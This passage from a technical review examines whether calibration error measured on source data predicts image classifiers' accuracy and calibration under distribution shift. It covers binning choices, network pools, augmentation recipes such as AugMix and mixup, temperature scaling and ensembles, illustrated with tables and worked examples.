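These results also don't directly answer question (b), whether source calibration predicts target calibration. Each design's two ECE values come from two networks with different weights, whereas a trained network moved to a new hospital keeps its weights. A test with seven CLIP models comes closer, because CLIP can label both CIFAR datasets without further training. Calibration on one dataset again predicted calibration on the other poorly, especially after temperature scaling. But seven models is a small sample, and three had been adapted to fashion or satellite images.

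### Accuracy and robustness

Among the topology networks that were more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, those with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE. This pattern did not hold across all the topology networks. The relation between ECE and network size also varied between datasets. On ImageNet16-120, ECE rose from 3% to 8% as networks became wider, much as Minderer and colleagues found for larger models within most families, but on CIFAR-10 width made only a modest difference.

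Tao and colleagues then asked whether robustness could be used as a proxy for calibration. They compared ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with accuracy on images corrupted by noise, blur, frost or snow, and with accuracy under adversarial attack. Accuracy on the corrupted images is a kind of target accuracy, so the first comparison also tests question (a), whether source calibration predicts target accuracy.

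Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, every robustness measure correlated strongly with ECE. Among the top 4,000, most of these measures, including accuracy on snowy images, no longer correlated with ECE, though accuracy under one type of adversarial attack still did. Robustness could therefore serve as a proxy for calibration only among the most accurate networks.

The result for the top 1,000 looks favourable for question (a), but source accuracy also correlated highly with ECE in that group. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, Tao and colleagues did not adjust for source accuracy, so their result doesn't show that ECE would improve a user's choice of model.

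### How the number of bins changes the order

The next table gives Kendall correlations between rankings of the topology networks by ECE on CIFAR-10, computed with different numbers of bins.

| Numbers of bins compared | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 100 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 15 and 200 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 15 and 500 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
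| 200 and 500 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Before scaling, measuring calibration with 15 bins and with 100 bins put 97% of pairs of architectures in the same order. After scaling, the two bin counts agreed on nearly three quarters of pairs, while 15 and 500 bins agreed on only about 55%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Tao and colleagues describe the correlation between bin counts after scaling as negligible, but this is true only of very different counts.

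Most of these networks are overconfident, which is probably why the number of bins matters little before scaling. If a network is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign and add up to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, however many bins there are. Temperature scaling removes most of this difference but leaves smaller gaps in both directions, which can cancel inside a wide bin.

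Such cancelling can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose networks P and Q each give half their answers with a confidence of 0.85 and half with 0.95, on enough images that sampling error is negligible.

| Network | Right at 0.85 | Right at 0.95 | Accuracy | ECE, 5 bins | ECE, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 92% | 87.0% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Q | 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 0.005 | 0.045 |

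With five bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1. Q is underconfident by 0.05 on half of them and overconfident by 0.04 on the other half, so the gaps nearly cancel. Ten bins separate the two halves, and Q then looks worse calibrated than P. The ten-bin values are correct because each bin contains only one confidence value. Someone choosing by those values would pick P, which makes more mistakes than Q.

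*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports this effect in practice, with the usual 15 bins underestimating calibration error for some networks and datasets.

### Too few images in each bin

Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because each bin then holds fewer images and the gaps that arise by chance grow. With $N$ images in $K$ equally full bins, the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated network is on average about

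$$0.8\,s\,\sqrt{K/N},$$

where $s$ is the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the bins and $p$ is the accuracy in a bin. Going from 15 bins to 100 multiplies this by 2.6, and going to 500 multiplies it by 5.8. Tao and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500. They used bins of equal width, so the formula applies only loosely, but the similarity suggests that much of the ECE they measured with many bins was due to chance. That would help explain why the rankings agreed so poorly after scaling.

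*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. In a million simulated samples of 200 images, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes sense because chance can only raise an error whose true value is zero.

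In accurate networks, the most confident bin also dominates ECE. Roelofs and colleagues use, as one example, a beta distribution of confidence with parameters 2.8 and 0.05, which puts about 93% of predictions in the top bin of 15. In a test set of 200 images, the other 14 bins then share about 14 images. If one of those bins holds a single image with a confidence of 0.7, its gap is 0.3 or 0.7, however well calibrated the network is. A larger test set reduces this noise, but the top bin still has 93% of the weight. ECE therefore mostly measures whether nearly certain answers are right often enough. It is little affected by the calibration of doubtful answers, which may be much more common on the target.

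These errors can change which method of correcting confidence looks best. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three such methods for each of ten networks. The choice matched the one implied by their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three networks. Their own measure, which uses bins with equal numbers of examples and adds more bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one to the next, matched for seven. The comparison is not exact because their best estimate came from fitted curves.

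*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a squared version of ECE and shows that its bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. It cites Futami and Fujisawa's proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of images. Tao and colleagues had 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images left after setting some aside for temperature scaling. If the constant of proportionality were 1, that many images would justify about 20 bins, far fewer than 500.

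*V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classification algorithm that learns from the network's outputs. To estimate the usual kind of calibration error, the algorithm only has to learn whether each stated probability is too high or too low. If it gets this wrong, the resulting bias is small wherever the network is nearly calibrated.

### Equal-count and class-wise bins

Equal-count bins avoid having bins with only one or two images. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every binned method they tested. They also cite earlier work by Nixon and others in which equal-count bins produced more stable rankings of correction methods. In Tao and colleagues' study, the equal-count version of ECE ranked networks much as ordinary ECE did, whether or not the pool included inaccurate networks. Switching to equal-count bins would therefore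 probably not have changed the study's main findings.

Class-wise calibration measures check the probabilities for each class separately, including classes the network did not choose. They agreed less well with the other measures. On ImageNet16-120, the class-wise version with equal-count bins correlated negatively with widely accepted measures, and Tao and colleagues judge it unreliable.

Their explanation is that an equal-count bin can cover too wide a range of probabilities when there are many classes. With 15 bins and 120 equally common classes, each bin holds eight times as many images as each class. The top bin for "goldfish" would therefore contain most of the goldfish and many other pictures, with probabilities from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Errors in opposite directions could cancel within that bin, and the remaining bins would contain almost only tiny probabilities. The problem is much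 smaller with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where the images of one class fill one and a half bins.

A measure that disagrees with the others is not necessarily wrong. ECE and most of the measures that agree with it compare a network's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right, so they can share a weakness, such as giving a good score to a network that has learned nothing.

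### How the pool sets the correlation

The choice of networks in a study can determine whether ECE appears to predict accuracy. Four good networks might have accuracies of 94%, 93%, 92% and 91%, and ECEs of 0.045, 0.055, 0.040 and 0.050. ECE and accuracy are uncorrelated among these four. If the study also includes four weak networks, with accuracies of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation between low ECE and high accuracy across all eight depends on how well calibrated the weak networks are.

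| Pool | ECE of the weak networks | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four good networks | – | 0 |
| With four overconfident failures | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.88 |
| With four that barely learned | 0.030, 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 | −0.88 |

In all three pools, ECE is useless for choosing among the four good networks, which are the only ones a user would consider.

The topology part of NATS-Bench includes blocks in which most connections pass on nothing, so some of its networks may barely learn. Weak networks with low ECE could explain why Tao and colleagues found that ECE was related to accuracy among networks above 90% accuracy but not in the whole pool. Limiting a pool to good networks more often weakens a correlation, because the remaining networks differ less. It can also produce a negative correlation, as it did between ECE on CIFAR-10 and ECE on ImageNet16-120.

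Even among networks with accuracy above 90%, the most accurate may not be the best calibrated. Tao and colleagues ran three search algorithms on CIFAR-10, once to find the most accurate network and once to maximize a score that gave extra weight to calibration. With two of the algorithms, the second search found networks with ECE about 0.3 points lower and accuracy 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. With random search, neither figure changed much. Choosing by calibration among the top networks can therefore lower accuracy slightly, even though more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated across the wider group.

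Other measures also behave differently in the two parts of the collection. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) computed quality measures from the networks' weights. Several correlated highly with test accuracy in the size part, but the same patterns did not appear in the topology part. A study using only the size part could have recommended measures that fail when designs differ in more than width.

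Merging easy and hard datasets can reverse the trend found within each. Suppose three networks on an easy dataset have accuracies of 94%, 93% and 92% and ECEs of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Three networks on a hard dataset have accuracies of 46%, 45% and 44% and ECEs of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. Within each dataset, the correlation between low ECE and high accuracy is −1. Across all six networks it is 0.54, because the hard dataset lowers accuracy and raises ECE for every network. Tao and colleagues avoided this by ranking the networks on each dataset separately, as Wenzel and colleagues did for each dataset pair.

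### Small images and artificial shifts

Testing so many networks makes these correlations precise for NATS-Bench, but it doesn't show that they hold elsewhere. The 32,768 size designs all share one block, and many differ only slightly in width. Much of the evidence on robustness and bin counts comes from the 6,466 topology designs. The images are at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks in the main collection weren't pre-trained, unlike most networks that users now choose between.

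Tao and colleagues did examine some pre-trained networks: the 11 transformers, the seven CLIP models and seven others that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used these to test how calibration measures agree with each other, across datasets and after temperature scaling, but not whether calibration predicts accuracy under a shift. The main robustness tests used adversarial attacks and artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Tao and colleagues also used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar data, but those share no classes with CIFAR-10, so they can't show which network would label familiar objects most accurately in a new setting. The study therefore has nothing like the hospital, camera-trap and satellite images in WILDS, where a user would most need to know whether source ECE helps.

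## Experiments that change augmentation, confidence scaling or ensembling

The networks in a large pool differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why low source ECE correlates with high target accuracy in one pool and not in another. Other experiments change one part of training or prediction and try to keep the rest fixed. They can show whether a change that improves source calibration also raises target accuracy. They also show how a ranking by calibration changes when the candidates were trained with different recipes, as downloaded networks often are.

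### Augmentation during fine-tuning

Among other settings, Wenzel and colleagues varied augmentation, the random changes made to training images. Besides the standard changes, they tried RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image. They averaged the two methods' results before comparing them with standard augmentation, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped more.

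The extra augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarially attacked images, especially on target data. It generally helped more when there were fewer training images, although accuracy with 100 images per class was an exception. The effect did not differ significantly between tasks.

Wenzel and colleagues checked the gains with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test and treated p-values above 0.05 as not significant. The test ranks the differences between paired results by size, then compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. For differences of +3, +2 and −1 points, the gains have a total rank of 5 and the loss has a rank of 1. With so many networks, even an average gain too small to be useful can be statistically significant.

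Their discussion of augmentation covers accuracy and does not mention calibration. They break down the correlations between source ECE and target error by task, type of shift and difficulty, but not by augmentation, so each correlation combines all three settings.

### What AugMix does to error and calibration

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, measured both error and calibration for several training recipes. Their own method, AugMix, makes three altered copies of each training image, applying one to three random operations to each copy. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. It also adds a second term to the loss,

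$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p,\,p',\,p''),$$

where $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ are the network's probabilities for the original and two AugMix versions of it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the three agree and grows as they differ.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They excluded operations that overlapped with these corruptions from AugMix. Their calibration error is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of 100 predictions, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The table gives averages over four architectures, in percent. Cutout blanks out part of each training image, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and mixup blends two whole images. AutoAugment uses a set of operations found by an automated search, and adversarial training uses images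 altered to fool the network.

| Training recipe | Source error | Source calibration error | Target error | Target calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 5.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.7 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 4.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.9 |
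| AugMix | 5.1 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Across the seven training recipes, source calibration error and target error were almost uncorrelated (Spearman −0.04). AugMix had the best source calibration, and compared with standard training it more than halved target error and improved target calibration. But CutMix, with the second-best source calibration, had the highest target error, and mixup had the second-lowest target error despite having the worst source calibration.

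Source error is no better a predictor here, with a correlation of about −0.3. Apart from adversarial training, the recipes differ by only half a percentage point in source error, but their target errors range from 12.5% to 30.3%. Source calibration error is also almost unrelated to target calibration error (0.07). On question (c), target calibration and target accuracy do go together for these recipes, since calibration error and classification error on the target have a correlation of 0.82.

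Hendrycks and colleagues also tested parts of AugMix separately on a Wide ResNet. Standard training gave a target error of 26.9%. Random operations without mixing reduced it to 17.0%, or to 14.7% with the JS term added. Mixing without the JS term gave 13.1%, and full AugMix gave 11.2%. They report only error, so it is unclear whether the parts that improved accuracy also improved calibration.

On ImageNet, adding training images redrawn in other visual styles to AugMix raised source error from 22.4% to 25.2% but lowered the average error on corrupted images, measured relative to AlexNet's, from 68.4% to 64.9%. Selecting by source accuracy would therefore have picked the recipe that did worse on corrupted images.

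### Mixup, label smoothing and underconfidence

Mixup usually blends the labels as well as the images. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns to be less confident. The source calibration error of 13.9% probably reflects underconfidence, because the mixup networks are right on 94.8% of source images and their mean confidence can exceed their accuracy by at most 5.2 points. Overconfidence could produce an error of 13.9% only if the mistakes were heavily concentrated in a few confident bins. The calibration error was also lower on corrupted images than on source images, as it was for the underconfident recent networks that Hekler and colleagues studied.

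Mixup may not be the only reason for the lower target error, because Hendrycks and colleagues also used weaker weight decay with mixup (0.0001) than with the other recipes (0.0005).

Label smoothing has a similar effect on confidence but leaves the images alone. With $C$ classes and a smoothing strength $\lambda$, it replaces label probabilities $y_k$ of 1 and 0 with

$$\tilde y_k=(1-\lambda)\,y_k+\frac{\lambda}{C}.$$

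If label $k$ has a true probability of $q_k$ for some input, the output that minimizes expected log loss is $(1-\lambda)q_k+\lambda/C$. The labels' ranking by probability stays the same, so an ideal network trained this way gives the same answers with less confidence.

Suppose a ten-class network is right 95% of the time on source data and assigns 0.95 confidence to every prediction. Smoothing with $\lambda=0.05$ lowers its confidence to $0.95\times0.95+0.005=0.9075$, which raises source ECE from 0 to 0.0425. On a target where the network is right 80% of the time and its unsmoothed confidence is 0.90, the same smoothing lowers confidence to 0.86 and reduces ECE from 0.10 to 0.06, and accuracy doesn't change on either dataset.

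Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar result on real shifts. They trained six architectures from scratch on eight datasets, using five loss functions. One loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which lowers the loss when the network's outputs have higher entropy. Before any correction of the confidences, this loss gave the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight datasets. On two of them, whose targets contain different subtypes of each class, it halved target ECE compared with ordinary training. Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularization was as consistent by itself.

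Target accuracy was similar for all five losses, so it does not explain the improvement in calibration. The results were similar for networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models, where the combined loss gave the best target calibration on six of the eight datasets. That loss often worsened source calibration, so a user who chose the network with the lowest source ECE could miss the networks that were best calibrated on the target. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no loss was consistently better than ordinary training.

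### Mixing recipes can reverse the correlation

Hendrycks et al. and Roschewitz et al. report average accuracy and calibration for each recipe but do not calculate how well source calibration ranks the networks within a recipe. Wenzel et al. combine the recipes in their correlations. As a result, none of the three gives separate correlations for augmented and unaugmented networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues do list their CIFAR-10 results for each architecture, which allows a small version of the calculation. The next table gives Spearman correlations between source values and target error. A positive correlation means networks with a lower source value tend to make fewer mistakes on corrupted images.

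| Pool | Networks | Source calibration error | Source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mixup | 4 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| AugMix | 4 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Standard training and mixup | 8 | −0.78 | 0.44 |
| Standard training and AugMix | 8 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Source calibration barely predicts target error among networks trained with the same recipe, whether standard, mixup or AugMix. Better source calibration correlates strongly with higher target error in a pool of standard and mixup networks, and moderately with lower target error in a pool of standard and AugMix networks. Both correlations arise mostly from differences between recipes. Mixup and AugMix both reduce target error, but mixup raises source calibration error and AugMix lowers it.

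Source error correlates positively in all five pools, but more weakly in the mixed pools. Across all seven recipes, the within-recipe correlations average 0.78 for source error and 0.13 for source calibration error. Each recipe has only four networks, and the same four architectures appear in every recipe, so these are not seven independent tests. The target also contains only artificial corruptions. Still, the choice of recipes alone can change the sign of a correlation, which could contribute to the conflicting results from larger pools.

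### Confidence correction as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods for improving the probabilities that networks give. They tested temperature scaling and dropout at prediction time, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. They also tested ensembles of ten separately trained copies of a network, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

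For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the shifts were 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The next table gives the quartiles of ECE over these 80 sets of corrupted images. ECE tended to rise with the strength of the corruption, so the upper quartile mostly reflects the stronger corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
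|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout has the lowest ECE at the lower quartile on both datasets, and the ensemble has the lowest at the upper quartile. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling also has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration and accuracy on source data do not usually lead to better calibration under shift. For candidates that differ in how developers obtained their probabilities, this is a negative answer to question (b), whether source calibration predicts target calibration.

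Better calibration on the target did not always mean better predictions either. At every quartile on corrupted ImageNet images, dropout had lower ECE than the uncorrected network but higher NLL (a median of 3.046 compared with 2.912). Its Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, was worse too. In Ovadia and colleagues' ImageNet tables, dropout did better than temperature scaling only on ECE, although they write that it was consistently better.

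Source accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the probabilities on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted the digits a long way. On these altered digits, the methods had similar accuracy, but SVI was less confident and had higher entropy. Choosing the network with the lowest target entropy would therefore have counted against SVI even though it was about as accurate as the others.

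Temperature scaling on source data can make target calibration worse, as Gong and colleagues found on OfficeHome. On ad-click data with some of the categories randomly reassigned, temperature scaling raised median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829.

These comparisons sometimes change more than one thing at once. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters separately for each method, except on ImageNet. For SVI on CIFAR-10, they also removed batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, and changed the activation function.

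Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the source images used to fit temperature scaling and other corrections. They used about one texture photograph for every ten source images, and the textures belonged to none of the task's classes. For individual networks trained from scratch, this improved calibration on the target data for all eight datasets, even those with medical images that look nothing like textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for distribution shift.

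But source ECE rose substantially on several datasets. A ranking by source ECE would then penalize a temperature-scaled network even though its accuracy was unchanged and its confidences were more useful on the target.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. For one input, let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be the members' lists of probabilities, $\bar f$ their average and $B$ the Brier score. Then

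$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}B(f_m)-B(\bar f)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how much the members disagree and can't be negative, so the ensemble's Brier score is at least as good as the members' average score on any dataset, source or target. If two networks give a tumour patch probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives 0.7 and scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the disagreement term.

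In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles gain more out of distribution than their better in-distribution performance would predict. They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and trained more to build ensembles of four copies. They then plotted each network's and ensemble's out-of-distribution performance against its in-distribution performance.

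The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks for classification error, NLL, Brier score and one measure of calibration. For classification error, the coefficients of the separate trend lines differed by at most 1%. An ensemble was no more accurate on the target than a single network with the same source accuracy. The trend for NLL was less linear, but ensembles and single networks still showed no visible difference. Ensembles that combined different architectures gave the same result.

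This result is consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles were the most accurate method under shift. They compared ensembles with single copies of the same architecture, while Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with networks that performed equally well on source data. For example, a single wide ResNet and an ensemble of four smaller ones both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Enlarging a network does not always give the same benefit as ensembling, though. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong corruption.

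Someone choosing a model can therefore use source accuracy to rank ensembles and single networks together on these datasets. This may not work on hospital or camera-trap data, where even single networks do not always follow a common trend.

Abe and colleagues, like Wenzel and colleagues, found little correlation between source and target ECE among single networks. But source and target were strongly related when calibration was measured by the square root of the squared calibration error. The trend was linear on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses pictures from ImageNet. On ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the networks split into two groups by architecture, one with low target calibration error and one with high. The answer to question (b) can therefore depend on whether the measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

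One possible reason is that squaring gives more weight to large gaps on uncommon inputs. Suppose one network has a gap of 0.02 on every source image, and another has a gap of 0.20 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.02, but the root mean squared gap is 0.02 for the first and 0.063 for the second. If the inputs with the large gap make up 40% of the target, the second network's ECE rises to 0.08. Abe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

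Ensembling also affects the ranking by source ECE because an ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed the average of its members' mean confidences. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks and applied temperature scaling either to each member or to the ensemble. Scaling the members gave better target calibration, while scaling the ensemble often gave better source calibration. This may be because averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident on source data, which offsets some of its overconfidence on the target. Adding textures, which had helped single networks, often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

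### Causes and useful signals

Temperature scaling can improve calibration but not accuracy. AugMix improves both, but it changes what the network learns from images as well as how confident it is, so the results don't show that better calibration caused the accuracy gain. CutMix and mixup show that a training recipe can improve either source calibration or target accuracy while worsening the other.

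A signal can be useful for choosing a network without causing high accuracy. In the pool of standard and AugMix networks, low source calibration error was a moderately good sign of high target accuracy because AugMix produced both. But a user who knew how each network was trained would do better to ignore calibration and pick an AugMix network. All four AugMix networks had target errors of 15.0% or less, compared with 26.9% or more for the four standard networks.

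Source ECE would be more valuable if it helped choose between networks trained with the same recipe, since these can't be ranked by recipe. A good test would calculate the correlation between source ECE and target accuracy separately for each recipe, before and after temperature scaling. Wenzel and colleagues' networks suit this test because their design has 72 networks for each combination of augmentation setting and full training dataset.
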